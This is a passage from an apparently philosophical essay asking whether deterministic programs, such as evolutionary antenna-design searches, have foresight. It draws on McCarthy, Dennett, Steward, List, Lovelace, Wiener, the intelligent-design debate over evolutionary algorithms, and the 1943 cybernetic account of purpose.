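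The reply works only for machines that have a model of the future. Thompson's search on the chip measured circuits without forecasting anything, and truly random changes would not have given it any more foresight. The cat may not be a clear case of foresight either, since a reflex could turn it over without anything in it representing the landing.

### McCarthy's greedy John

In *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2005), the computer scientist John McCarthy describes how a deterministic process can choose between alternatives. The process first looks ahead by computing the possible actions and their consequences, then performs the action whose consequences it ranks highest. McCarthy calls this a simple form of free will, and it doesn't require the chooser to be aware of having a choice.

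His theory uses these expressions:

- Result(a, s) is the situation that action a would produce in situation s.
- Prefers(actor, s₁, s₂) means that the actor prefers situation s₁ to situation s₂.
- Choose(actor, a₁, a₂, s) is a₁ if Prefers(actor, Result(a₁, s), Result(a₂, s)), and otherwise a₂.
- Occurs(Does(actor, Choose(actor, a₁, a₂, s)), s) means that in situation s the actor does whatever Choose picks.

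Result gives an outcome for each action but doesn't specify which action the actor will take. On its own, it is a nondeterministic theory with a branch for every option. The rule for choosing an action selects one branch, which makes the whole process deterministic.

McCarthy's example is greedy John, who always prefers the situation in which he has more money. In situation S₀ he can do A₁ or A₂:

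Result(A₁, S₀) = S₁, and Wealth(John, S₁) = $2 million

Result(A₂, S₀) = S₂, and Wealth(John, S₂) = $1 million

John prefers S₁ to S₂ because $2 million is more than $1 million, so Choose picks A₁ and John does it. S₂ never comes about, but John's choice depended on comparing it with S₁. If A₂ had led to $3 million, the same procedure would have picked A₂. The alternatives are branches in John's theory of the world, so he can compare them even if the world has only one future.

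McCarthy notes that the situations an agent computes are approximations, not complete states of the world. The NASA team's simplified simulation produced such approximations, and the scoring function served as Prefers. McCarthy adds that making Result probabilistic, or even quantum, would not change the nature of the choice.

An earlier paper, McCarthy (2000), defines a sense in which part of a deterministic machine can do something that it won't do. McCarthy determines what a part can do by imagining its output wire disconnected and asking what would happen if other signals were sent along that wire. In a simplified version of his example, a counter starts at 0. At each step it adds the number it receives from part A and twice the number it receives from part B, and neither part ever sends a negative number. The machine's rules make A send 2 at the first step, so the counter goes to 2 and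 never shows 1. A could have made it show 1 by sending 1, so A is in the position McCarthy describes as "I can, but I won't". B could not have made it show 1, because the 2 from A takes the counter past 1 whatever B sends.

He argues that a program which decides by reasoning needs this sense of "can". It hasn't computed what it will do until it finishes reasoning, so until then it has to treat every action it can take in this sense as available. An engineer comparing two antennas likewise has to treat both as available, because she couldn't compare them if she had to start from the fact that she would choose the second.

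### The same moves from a table

Noughts and crosses has few enough positions for a programmer to list a good move for each one. McCarthy compares a program that looks up its moves in such a table with the usual kind, which considers its options. Both could make the same moves in every game, but only the program that considers options has free will in his sense. His real example is from chess, where Ken Thompson (not the Thompson of the chip experiment) built programs that used tables for endgames with five or fewer pieces. McCarthy concludes that whether a program chooses depends on its structure as well as its behaviour.

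Dennett makes a similar distinction in the Reason interview, using terms from the AI theorist Gary Drescher. A "situation-action machine" follows rules of the form "in situation X, do A", like a person who consults a list in his wallet when a decision comes up. A "choice machine" works out what would happen if it took each action, and chooses by how much it values each outcome.

The difference between the two programs matters, even though they make the same moves in the ordinary game, because they would respond differently to a change in the goal. Suppose the players change the rules of noughts and crosses so that three in a row loses. A programmer can reverse the scores for winning and losing in the look-ahead program, and it will play the new game well. The table will keep giving moves that complete a row until somebody works out a new table.

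Somebody may also have used a lot of look-ahead to fill in the table, just as the engineer's simulator looked ahead before her one-pass network learned to output designs. Good moves from the table are then evidence of foresight at an earlier stage, not in the program that reads it. Likewise, an engineer who takes a beam's thickness from a handbook may be relying on calculations somebody else made decades ago. McCarthy observes that people often practise an action to replace deliberate choice with an automatic response, so a person can stop using foresight for a task she once had to think through.

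### Dennett on avoidance and inevitability

In *Freedom Evolves* (2003), Dennett argues that determinism does not make everything inevitable. His main example is the mathematician John Horton Conway's Game of Life. Steward's *Determinism and Inevitability* (2006) explains the game and Dennett's argument, then criticises the argument.

The game takes place on a grid of cells. Each cell is on or off and has eight neighbours. At every step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. Suppose the only cells on are three in a horizontal row. The middle cell has two neighbours on, so it stays on. The end cells have one each, so they turn off. The cells directly above and below the middle one have three each, so they turn on. The row has become a column, and after another step it will be a row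 again.

This rule and the starting pattern fix everything that follows. But people who build large patterns think about shapes rather than individual cells. Gliders are five-cell shapes that travel across the grid, and eaters can destroy a glider in four steps and then repair themselves. Builders also design patterns that block or deflect whatever would break them up. Dennett describes such patterns as avoiding harm. He argues that if some deterministic worlds contain things that avoid harms, then some harms in those worlds are avoidable rather than inevitable, so determinism does not imply inevitability.

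Dennett anticipates the objection that nobody in a deterministic world can really avoid anything, because that would mean changing something that was going to happen. He replies with the example of a person who dodges a baseball. The ball was never really going to hit her, because light from it set off the movement that took her out of its path, but we still naturally say that she avoided it.

Steward accepts the talk of avoidance for the sake of argument and asks what was not inevitable. If the answer is the blow from the ball, nobody disagrees. People who think determinism makes everything inevitable mean everything that actually happens, and the blow did not happen.

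Dennett might say instead that the ball could have hit her, so her escape was not inevitable. This depends on the meaning of "could have", which he explains with a short putt that the philosopher J. L. Austin missed. On a narrow reading, only situations exactly like the real one count, and under determinism Austin misses in all of them. On a broad reading, slightly different situations also count, and he makes the putt in some of those. Dennett thinks the broad reading is the useful one. On that reading, the engineer's program could have produced a different antenna, since a different seed might have led to one.

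Steward argues that if "possible" has two readings, "inevitable" must have two as well. The miss was inevitable on the narrow reading but not on the broad one. Dennett appeals to the word's origin in the idea of what someone cannot avoid, but people can still use it for whatever was bound to happen. Someone who fears determinism may want to know what she could have done in the actual situation, so it is little comfort that she could have acted differently if something had been slightly different.

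Steward also denies that "could have" refers to similar situations. In her view, saying that Austin could have holed the putt means that he had the ability to hole it at the time. He was a good golfer on form, facing a short putt in a light wind, so he could have holed it with everything exactly as it was. She concludes that our world contains alternative possibilities, while the Game of Life does not. On her view, everyday claims about what people could have done are therefore a reason to doubt that our world is deterministic.

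Steward's criticism works against Dennett's claim about inevitability, but foresight requires less than he was trying to prove. Saying that the sight of the ball guided the dodge roughly means that the person would not have moved if she had not seen it coming. This is a claim about what would have happened, and Steward is willing, at least for the sake of argument, to let people assess such claims by imagining slightly different situations. Premise 1 needs a stronger claim about what could have happened, and it is not clear why foresight should need that too.

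Avoidance doesn't require foresight either. An eater survives a glider without representing it in advance. McCarthy similarly points out that a blink reflex protects an animal's eye without the animal considering anything, whereas deciding whether to go through some bushes by weighing the advantages against the danger to the eye involves comparing outcomes.

Dennett's chess programs are closer to foresight. Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?* quotes a passage in which Dennett and Christopher Taylor compare a deterministic universe to a computer playing games of chess. The programs use pseudo-random numbers to make some of their choices. Suppose one program looks further ahead than another and wins 900 games out of 1,000. If the games are rerun with the same seed, it wins the same 900, still because it looks further ahead. With a truly random source instead, the games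 would differ from run to run, but neither program would look any further ahead. Taylor and Dennett conclude that indeterminism adds no worthwhile possibilities or abilities.

Dennett even thinks determinism helps foresight. In the Reason interview, he says that someone who has to cross a field in a thunderstorm has some hope of timing her run if the lightning is deterministic, but none if it strikes at random.

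### Alternatives at the level of agency

Nearly 60% of professional philosophers in a recent survey called themselves compatibilists, meaning they think free will is compatible with determinism (Christian List, *Can AI systems have free will?*, 2025). Some compatibilists think free will doesn't require alternatives. In earlier work, Dennett cited Martin Luther, who is supposed to have said "Here I stand; I can do no other" and still seems to have acted freely. But List thinks Luther could have recanted, though only by abandoning his values. List therefore still holds that free will requires alternatives, and he tries to show that a deterministic machine can have them.

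He sets three conditions for free will, which apply equally to people and machines. The agent must have intentional agency, meaning it can pursue goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. It must also have alternative possibilities to choose from. Finally, it must have causal control, meaning its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

For alternatives, List distinguishes two levels at which one can describe a machine. The micro-level consists of the exact states of its circuits, and the macro-level of the broader states that matter for explaining what it does. One macro-state can cover many micro-states. Suppose a program has just four exact states, and its rule takes state 1 to state 3 and state 2 to state 4:

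| Exact state now | Exact state next | Broad description now | Broad description next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Comparing two antennas | Keeps the long one |
| 2 | 4 | Comparing two antennas | Keeps the short one |

Each exact state has only one successor, so the program is deterministic at the micro-level. But the description "comparing two antennas" fits both state 1 and state 2, which lead to different choices, so either choice can follow at the macro-level. List argues that alternatives at this level are the ones that matter for free will.

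An incompatibilist, who thinks that free will and determinism cannot both exist, will say that the second possibility appears only because the description leaves something out. Checking whether the program is in state 1 or state 2 shows that only one choice can follow. McCarthy had described a similar case, in which superhuman Martians could work out a chess program's move from the electronics, while a human player might narrow it down only to two because of what he doesn't know. Nobody thinks that a music box chooses its notes, yet it would also have alternatives on a vague enough description, since "halfway through a tune" could precede a high note or a low one.

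List can answer the music box example because he counts macro-level alternatives only if the best explanation of a system treats it as an agent that chooses. He therefore does not attribute free will even to a simple chess computer. He thinks such explanations are often indispensable for people. A political scientist who explains why someone voted for one party assumes that the voter could have chosen another. Without that assumption, she would have to explain the vote the way a physicist explains the motion of air molecules.

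List's argument shows that a system can be deterministic at one level and not at another. This does not satisfy an incompatibilist who cares about the actual situation in every detail, because the exact state of the voter's brain and surroundings left her only one option, however useful it is to say that she had a choice. The two sides disagree about whether an action's freedom depends on the higher level, and List's argument does not show that it does.

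His condition of causal control may be more useful for foresight than his condition of alternatives. He gives the example of raising his arm to vote "yes" in a committee. He would not have raised it without the intention, and with the same intention he would have raised it in other, similar circumstances, even if his neurons had been in a slightly different state. By the same test, the greenhouse program's forecast controls the heater, although the program is deterministic. The program would have left the heater off if its forecast had been 9 °C, and it would have turned the heater on for any forecast below 5 °C, whatever the exact voltages in its circuits.

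### Would people have foresight in a deterministic world?

The argument's first premise is not specific to machines. If human brains are deterministic too, a person in a given state and situation has only one possible future, and the argument rules out foresight in the engineer as well as in her program. Boylston Chess Club's *Chess, Artificial Intelligence and Free Will?* (2005) quotes the AI researcher David McAllester as saying that when he has two options and has not decided between them, his situation seems no different from that of a chess computer that has not finished calculating.

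One could argue that determinism rules out foresight in machines but not in people, because people are not machines of the relevant kind. In *Machine intelligence*, Nadin (2018) contrasts artificial things, which react, with living things, which anticipate. He points out that no mechanical procedure can decide the truth of every mathematical statement, and that no computer can tell in every case whether a program will ever finish. People, he says, prove theorems without working mechanically, and they stop when they have succeeded or see that they can't. But the mathematical results concern procedures that would have to work in every case. They would separate people from computers only if people could succeed in every case, and a person who stops working on a hard problem hasn't necessarily solved it.

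Another way is to doubt, as Steward does, that our world is deterministic. But computers are part of the same world. If several futures are physically possible for Austin on the green, several are also possible for the engineer's computer, since a stray fault could change its next state. An incompatibilist can fairly reply that faults are not choices, and that real alternatives have to be under the agent's control. On that view, the program's problem is a lack of control, which making it less deterministic would not fix. Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, holds that the ability to control oneself is independent of both determinism and indeterminism.

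Determinism does not seem to rule out foresight. If physicists proved that the world is deterministic, it might follow that nobody deserves praise or blame, but it would be much stranger to conclude that nobody had ever taken an umbrella because they expected rain. Even someone who had given up on free will could ask a friend whether she had seen a traffic jam coming, and she could truthfully say that she had and took the train because of it.

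## If the programmers cannot predict the design, is the foresight still theirs?

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. In the last note, which Classics in the History of Psychology reproduces, she warned against exaggerating the engine's powers. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", though it can do whatever people know how to order it to do. She also wrote that it can follow a mathematical analysis but cannot anticipate any truth.

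Lovelace did not expect the engine's users to know its results in advance. In the note before this one, she writes that nobody needs to have worked a formula out beforehand, as long as they know which operations to go through. Her example is a set of about 295 numbers that describe irregularities in the Moon's motion. Astronomers had calculated them separately and disagreed about whether fourteen were positive or negative. Of the rest, only 101 matched exactly. She thought the engine would eliminate such errors of calculation. She also imagined people inventing mathematical laws arbitrarily and using the engine to get results they would not otherwise have thought of obtaining, though she doubted this would be of much practical use.

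So for Lovelace, people supply the procedure without necessarily knowing the result. In this sense, an engineer could originate everything her program does and still not know what the antenna will look like.

Alan Turing discussed Lovelace's remark in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), in a section whose opening appears in Quotewise's *Ada Lovelace*. He replied that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not calculated carefully enough what they would do. He thought that people who believe machines can't surprise us mistakenly assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. A person can know all the rules of chess, for example, without knowing whether White can force a win.

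Turing's surprise is evidence that he didn't foresee the result, not that the machine did. A man who adds up his spending badly may be surprised by his bank balance, but his surprise doesn't show that the balance has foresight.

### Wiener and Samuel

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the saying that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. His main evidence was a program that played checkers. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it, and its tactics could be "quite unforeseen". He accepted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they make, but worried that they would understand it too late. He wrote that if someone programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, unsold bottles may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six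 months earlier.

Arthur Samuel, who had written a well-known checkers program at IBM, replied in the journal Science four months later. In extracts published in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he says that a machine has no will and that, malfunctions aside, nothing comes out of it that has not been put in. He says its apparent intentions are the programmer's, or subsidiary intentions derived from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel did not come to accept Wiener's view. In a later comment, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he called another of Wiener's papers level-headed on the whole and contrasted it with the one from 1960.

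Samuel and Wiener could have agreed about every move in a game. Suppose the program unexpectedly gives up one piece to capture two. Wiener is right that the programmer did not foresee the sacrifice, and Samuel is also right that it follows from the aim and rules the programmer supplied, because he counts something as "put in" if it follows from the rules by any number of steps. By that standard, whoever settled the rules of chess put in every game anyone will ever play.

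### Why a fixed process can be hard to predict

Sometimes programmers cannot predict the design because the calculation is too long. Lovelace worked out that solving a certain set of ten equations would take 330 repetitions of the same short series of multiplications and a subtraction, which a patient person could do. But if a design program checks 8,000 candidates a second, a person who needs a minute for each would have to work for more than five days without sleep to check as many as the program does in one second.

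A shortcut can sometimes predict a program's output without running it. For example, one can find the sum of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 by multiplying 1,000 by 1,001 and halving the result, which gives 500,500. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for a typical evolutionary search, so finding out exactly what the program will produce takes about as much work as running it.

Another difficulty is that small differences can grow. Take the rule "double the number and drop whatever comes before the decimal point". Two people start with 0.1 and 0.101:

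| Doublings | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.101 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.808 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.464 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.712 |

The rule is fixed, but someone who measured the starting number only to the nearest hundredth could not predict its value after nine steps. This matters a great deal for forecasting the weather, but less for the engineer, who knows her program's input exactly. She still can't safely predict one run from another, because a slightly different specification may lead the program to keep a different candidate early on, and the two searches may then diverge.

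The programmer may also not have written the rules that determine the output. In the simplest game-playing programs that Wiener describes, she fixes the weight given to each feature of a position. A learning program adjusts these weights to fit the record of games it has won and lost. Suppose a program values a position at 3 points for each extra piece and 1 point for each available move. Position A, with two extra pieces and one move, scores 7, and position B, with one extra piece and three moves, scores 6. If the program's experience changes both weights to 2, A scores 6 and B scores 8, so the program now chooses B. The programmer wrote the rule for changing the weights, but to work out the new weights she would also have to follow the whole history of games.

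### A device that defeats predictions

A predictor with unlimited time and information could overcome all these difficulties. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, discusses a device that would defeat even such a predictor. It is a box with a green light and a red light. Someone enters a prediction of which light it will flash, and it flashes the other one. If p is the prediction and f(p) is the colour that follows, then:

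f(green) = red, and f(red) = green

A correct prediction would need p = f(p), and neither colour satisfies this. The box is deterministic and would be easy to build. Anyone who sees another person enter "green" can correctly predict red, provided she keeps the prediction to herself. The person making the entry can't predict correctly however much she knows, because her prediction is one of the causes of the outcome.

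The box seems to conflict with Pierre-Simon Laplace's 1814 claim that an intelligence which knew the forces and the position of everything in nature could calculate the whole future. Ismael replies that if determinism is true, the total state of the world fixes the future, but that no predictor inside the world can know that total state. Nothing travels faster than light, so something far away could affect the box a minute from now even though no information about it could have arrived yet.

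People can behave like the box. Ismael notes that anyone who wants to be disagreeable can do the opposite of what someone has just predicted, and that published election forecasts affect who turns out to vote. The engineer's program is different, because it never receives her guess about the antenna. If she added a rule that rejects any shape she has submitted as a guess, she could never submit the right answer, but the program would not have gained any foresight.

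### Unpredictable things and predictable people

A roulette wheel is unpredictable but has no foresight. A person with foresight can also be easy to predict. A woman may know that her husband will take his umbrella because she knows that he checks the forecast and hates getting wet. Her prediction is reliable only because he thinks ahead. Wiener mentions that Napoleon, fighting the Austrians in Italy, relied on his knowledge of their commander Wurmser's rigid habits, but this doesn't show that Wurmser had no plans.

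If the programmers did not foresee a design, it doesn't follow that the program did. Thompson did not predict his circuit, and his program made no forecasts, so as far as anyone can tell, no person or program foresaw it.

### Some antenna or this antenna

The organiser of a raffle knows that somebody will win the hamper. She does not know that Mr Hughes will win it. Similarly, the engineer may foresee either of two things:

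- that there will be some antenna that meets the specification
- of this particular antenna, that it will meet the specification

To foresee that the program will work, the programmer needs confidence in the method. To foresee the crooked shape, she must have it in mind, or at least be able to pick it out, before the program produces it. She can foresee that the program will work without foreseeing the shape, and then it is natural to say that she knew it would work but had no idea what it would come up with.

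A programmer may not even know beforehand that the search will succeed. Thompson could hardly have been certain of success before he tried. In other cases, the programmers know part of the design in advance. The ST5 team knew before their first search that the antenna would have four identical arms, because they had decided that it would, but they had no such knowledge of how the arms would bend. Their expectation of four identical arms was a little like the predictions Ismael describes, which are bound to come true because making them settles the matter.

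At the start, the program lacks the crooked shape just as the engineer does, so it does not simply foresee whatever she failed to. Once the shape appears among the candidates, the program's simulator supplies the specific forecast that the engineer's general expectation left out. Similarly, someone who commissions a portrait expects a good likeness, while the painter works out where the light will fall on the nose.

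### The intelligent-design dispute

Supporters of intelligent design hold that an intelligent cause best explains certain features of living things. The great majority of biologists reject this and think natural selection and other undirected processes can explain those features. Evolutionary search became part of the dispute because it also uses random variation and selection, and people can inspect the program.

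Stephen Meyer, a leading supporter of intelligent design, thinks nature could not produce these features without foresight. In a 2004 article, which the physicist Dave Thomas quotes in *Target?* (2006), Meyer argues that selection cannot favour a useful sequence before the sequence exists. He says that programs that imitate evolution succeed only because the programmer gives them a target and they reward closeness to it. *A Fatal Argument Against Intelligent Design Theory*, a critic's blog essay, quotes a description of intelligent agents as different because they "have foresight" and can select functional goals before those goals exist. If this is right, any foresight apparent in an evolved antenna belongs to the person who wrote the program.

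William Dembski, another supporter, makes the argument in terms of information. His "law of conservation of information", as the blog essay explains it, allows a mindless process to transform or pass on the information found in designed things but not to increase the total. He and the engineer Robert Marks have also proposed a way to measure the help that a search receives. If a blind search succeeds with probability p and the assisted search with probability q, the "active information" is:

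I = log₂(q/p)

Each time the help doubles the chance of success, it adds one bit. Suppose a bicycle lock has 1,000 combinations and a thief has one try. If he learns the first digit, his chance rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, so he has received log₂(10) bits, or about 3.3.

The usual target of this argument is a program from Richard Dawkins's *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). It starts with 28 random characters and changes them until they read "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL". With 27 possible characters in each place, there are about 1.2 × 10⁴⁰ strings, so a single blind guess has almost no chance of hitting the phrase. The program is almost certain to reach it, so by the formula it has received about 133 bits of help. The source of that help is obvious, because the program contains the phrase and scores each string by its resemblance to it. Dawkins called the example misleading in this respect,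 since evolution has no distant target.

The critics' answer is to write a program that contains no target. Thomas (2010), in *War of the Weasels*, describes one that looks for the shortest network of straight lines connecting a set of points. The lines may meet at extra junctions. For the corners of a square with sides of length 1, some of the possible networks are:

| Network | Total length |
|---|---|
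| Three sides of the square | 3 |
| Both diagonals | 2√2 ≈ 2.83 |
| Two extra junctions joined by a line, with two corners connected to each | 1 + √3 ≈ 2.73 |

The last network is the shortest possible. Thomas's scoring function adds up the lengths of the lines and gives a score of 100,000 to any network that leaves a point unconnected. Shorter networks are more likely to reproduce. The function does not describe the shortest network or any other solution. In his earlier tests with five points, the program found the shortest network only about once in 200 runs and usually ended with a slightly longer one.

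Thomas then chose six points for which he expected the answer to be two bowtie shapes side by side, with a total length of 1,839 units. After running the program 300 times overnight, he found much shorter networks. In the best one, the two bowties were twisted and joined in the middle. He had expected the program to find short networks, but he had predicted the wrong one.

Supporters of intelligent design replied that "shorter is better" already specifies the target, because the solution is by definition the shortest network. Salvador Cordova, a software engineer among them, compared this to shooting a paintball at a bullseye on someone's shirt and claiming not to have aimed at the person wearing it. Thomas answered that an instruction to build a vehicle that can take people to the Moon and back does not contain the plans for the Apollo spacecraft. He also challenged readers to find the six-point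 solution. Fifteen people did, but Cordova submitted a slightly longer network.

The two sides are using different senses of "specify". A description can determine an answer that nobody has in mind. "The tallest person in Norway" picks out one person, even if the speaker has no idea who it is. Cordova is right that Thomas's scoring function and the six points determine the shortest network in the same way. But if that means the program was given its solution in advance, then so was anyone who starts a crossword with a unique solution, and that person still has to solve it. Foresight requires a representation of the outcome, so even if all the information in a design came from the programmer in Dembski's sense, it would not follow that the programmer foresaw the design.

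### How much the programmers contribute

The programmer's contribution may still be much larger than Thomas's account suggests. Peter Jeavons, a computer scientist at Oxford, thinks people underestimate how hard it is to make an evolutionary search work. In *The Design of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022), he says that good results generally come only after a lot of adjusting. The programmer must choose how large the population should be, how to select parents, how often to make random changes, how to combine two parents, and when to stop.

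Jeavons also has a different explanation of why Dawkins's program succeeds so easily. Its score is a sum of separate scores for each letter:

score = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g₂₈(x₂₈)

The program can therefore correct each letter without regard to the others, and no string is more than 28 changes from the phrase. Most scoring functions are not like this. Jeavons imagines scoring the whole string by how plausible it is as something Hamlet would say. Nearly every random string would score zero, so the program would have no indication of what to change. He also gives the example of a lock and its key. Once the key fits, changing either one alone will probably stop the key from working, so a program that makes one small change at a time may get stuck with a poor lock.

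He relates this to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which says that a search using no information about a problem's structure does no better than blind search when averaged over all possible scoring functions. For example, if there are two candidates, A and B, and each can score 0 or 1, there are four possible scoring functions. A program that tries A first finds a 1 immediately in two of the four cases, and so does a program that tries B first. Neither is better unless someone knows something about the problem. The theorem's relevance is open to dispute, as Jeavons admits, because real problems are not a random sample of all possible problems.

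Lumbreras, Oviedo and Jeavons (2026), in *The Design Argument Revisited through Evolutionary Computation*, take a position between the two camps. They think Dawkins's example is misleading and point out that engineers who already had the perfect design would not need the program. But engineers supply the coding, the rule that turns a list of numbers or commands into a design, and Lumbreras and colleagues say this works much like a target. A good coding excludes most nonsensical designs, which engineers call "monsters", while a bad one can make a valid solution unreachable. If the programmer leaves the other settings at their defaults, the search generally produces nothing useful.

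The article's purpose is theological. It suggests that a God who created through evolution would be more like an engineer who sets up a search than a watchmaker, and would value diversity and adaptability more than static perfection. Such a creator could establish the conditions for life without fixing the form of every organism. Lumbreras and colleagues are cautious about this because it relies on two analogies, one between biological evolution and computing and the other between computing and divine design.

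The need for tuning is a good reason to give programmers more credit for the results, but it is weaker evidence that they foresaw those results, because much of the tuning is trial and error. A programmer whose last three runs got stuck may increase the rate of random changes and expect the next run to go better, without knowing what it will find. The need for tuning also doesn't show that nature's conditions required a designer. All these examples involve engineers, so we can't use them to determine whether suitable conditions could arise without one.

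Part of the dispute would remain even if everyone agreed about the programs. Dembski says that choice characterises an intelligent cause. The blog essay takes him to mean free will that physical causes do not determine. On that reading, a deterministic program could never be an intelligent cause, whatever it computed about the future, and people would qualify only if their choices were undetermined. The essay objects that nobody knows whether human choices are undetermined.

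### The argument from outside origin

Wyard, in *Digital Computers will Always be Machines*, makes a more general argument, about agency. He denies that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, was capable of it. Digital machines are deterministic, he says, so we can always trace their behaviour "after the fact" to the programmer, the environment or both. Applied to foresight, the argument would be:

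1. Everything a digital machine does traces to sources outside it.
2. If everything a thing does traces to outside sources, any foresight it seems to have belongs to those sources.
3. Therefore a digital machine has no foresight of its own.

The first premise is plausible enough if "traces to" means that the outside sources were sufficient causes. The second is doubtful, because tracing something after the fact is different from foreseeing it. An investigator can trace a forest fire to a cigarette even if the smoker never imagined a fire.

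The second premise also creates a problem when applied to people. The engineer did not choose her genes, her first language or her physics teacher. If her brain is deterministic, everything she does traces to causes that existed before she was born. Under the premise, her foresight would then belong to her parents and teachers, then to their ancestors, and eventually to organisms that had no foresight. It would be better to conclude that foresight can arise in something whose causes lacked it.

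Defenders of the argument can point out that a programmer wrote the program for a purpose, whereas evolution had no purpose in producing people. The program's foresight could therefore belong to the programmer, but there is no one behind evolution to whom ours could belong. People who believe that God designed us would reject this contrast. Even without God, it doesn't distinguish programmers from teachers, who also have purposes. A chess coach trains a pupil to look ahead, but we don't say that the coach foresaw the trap the pupil sets ten years later.

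Samuel thought the difference between people and machines was human will. He wrote that anyone who disagreed with him about machines must either believe in magic or believe that human will is an illusion and people act as mechanically as machines. He evidently found both hard to accept. But even if Samuel were wrong about the will, people would still act on their forecasts, as with the man and his umbrella. Wyard limits his claim to systems that are digital at their core, and concedes that the matter is less simple for robots whose intelligence depends partly on their bodies and surroundings.

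Suppose a father teaches his daughter to read weather maps. Years after his death, she sees a storm on the map for Tuesday and cancels a sailing trip. He gave her the method, and he may have expected it to keep her safe, but he did not foresee Tuesday's storm. The programmer who wrote the greenhouse program is in much the same position on the night it predicts 3 °C. She expected some cold nights when she wrote it, but on this one she may be asleep and unaware of the temperature.

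## When does a machine have a goal, and is the goal its own?

The greenhouse program turns on the heater because its forecast of 3 °C is below 5 °C, the lowest temperature the seedlings can survive. In a cold store, where people want 3 °C, the same forecast would not lead a program to turn on a heater. So to act on a forecast, the program also needs something like a goal. A courier has the goal of delivering a parcel, even if someone else chose the destination, while the courier's van has a use but no goal. To decide whether the program is more like the courier or the van, we need to know what it takes to have a goal, and then what would make a goal the program's own.

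### Purpose as correction by feedback

During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project was not a success, but it led Wiener to think about systems that reduce the gap between their present state and an intended one. Wiener and Bigelow wrote up the idea with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), which applied one definition of purpose to both animals and machines.

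The 1943 paper "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" classifies behaviour by what goes into a thing and what comes out, ignoring how the thing works. Behaviour is active if the thing supplies the energy for it, so a thrown ball is passive. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the thing reaches a definite "correlation" in time or space with another object or event. Not all machines are purposeful by this definition. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its hands are not moving towards any final condition. A torpedo that steers towards its target is purposeful in itself.

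The torpedo uses negative feedback, which means that its error, the gap between its present state and the goal, controls what it does next. For example, if it points 10 degrees to the right of a ship and each correction turns it back by k times its error, then:

next error = (1 − k) × present error

With k = 0.5, the error shrinks from 10 degrees to 5, then 2.5. With k = 2.5, the torpedo overcorrects, so the error grows from 10 degrees on one side to 15 on the other, then 22.5 on the first side, and the torpedo misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this failure with a symptom of damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain. A patient with this damage who lifts a glass of water to his mouth swings his hand back and forth more and more widely until the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

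Some actions are too fast to correct once they begin. A frog striking at a fly gets no further information from the fly during the strike. Rosenblueth and colleagues still called such behaviour purposeful, because signals from the goal had directed it at some point.

They also ranked purposeful behaviour by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba follows a source, apparently without predicting the source's path. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be, which is a first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires second-order prediction, because the thrower has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone. Shooting with a bow requires a still higher order. They thought that rats and dogs were probably limited to low orders, and that people might be capable of quite high ones.

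Predictive behaviour alone is not enough to establish foresight. Suppose a mouse starts 4 metres north of a cat and runs east at 3 metres per second, while the cat runs at 5. If the cat heads for a point 3 metres east of where the mouse started, they both arrive after one second. The cat might have represented that point, but it would take the same path if it only followed the rule "run at full speed in the direction that keeps the mouse due north".

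A design program poses a different problem for the method. An observer of the ST5 search would have seen a specification go in and an antenna design come out about ten hours later. The program made all its corrections in between, by dropping candidates with poor scores. To find the feedback, the observer would have to look inside the program and treat the simulator as the search's environment.

*CCI 2.1. Organism and Artifact*, Gaian Systems' commentary on the 1943 paper, points out that the paper also relies on more than outward behaviour. The 1943 paper bases the idea of purpose on voluntary action, and says that a person who lifts a glass selects a purpose, not particular muscle movements. Which purpose she selects is a fact about what goes on inside her.

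### Searching for something that isn't there

Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, made several objections to the account. (He is not the Christopher Taylor who wrote with Dennett.) Rosenblueth and colleagues had defined behaviour as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings, which means that a rock behaves whenever something moves past it. They also had not defined "correlation".

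A more serious problem is that people pursue goals that do not exist or that they never reach. A woman may spend an hour searching her flat for keys that fell into a river on her way home. Her purpose is obvious, but the flat contains no keys to send her signals, and the search will not end with her finding them. If a goal has to be a state that the behaviour reaches, she has no goal. Otherwise, an observer needs some other way to tell which state is the goal.

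The torpedo has the opposite problem of reaching too many states. It touches the hull, explodes and sinks the ship, and its fragments settle on the seabed. Any of these could count as a definite relation to another object. Taylor thought it was difficult to pick one as the goal without tacitly relying on the purposes of the people who built the torpedo.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year with an example that *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes. A car follows a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis whether a human being or a set of mechanical sense organs and controls was driving the car. They held that purpose is useful in science only if we can recognise it from what a thing does.

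The man on the road has good reason to agree, since he can expect either car to turn when he turns. But the example works because we can see the chase. If the man hides in a shop and the driver parks outside to wait, an observer sees only a parked car. The driver's purpose hasn't changed, and, as Taylor also noted, he doesn't need to watch his own behaviour to know it.

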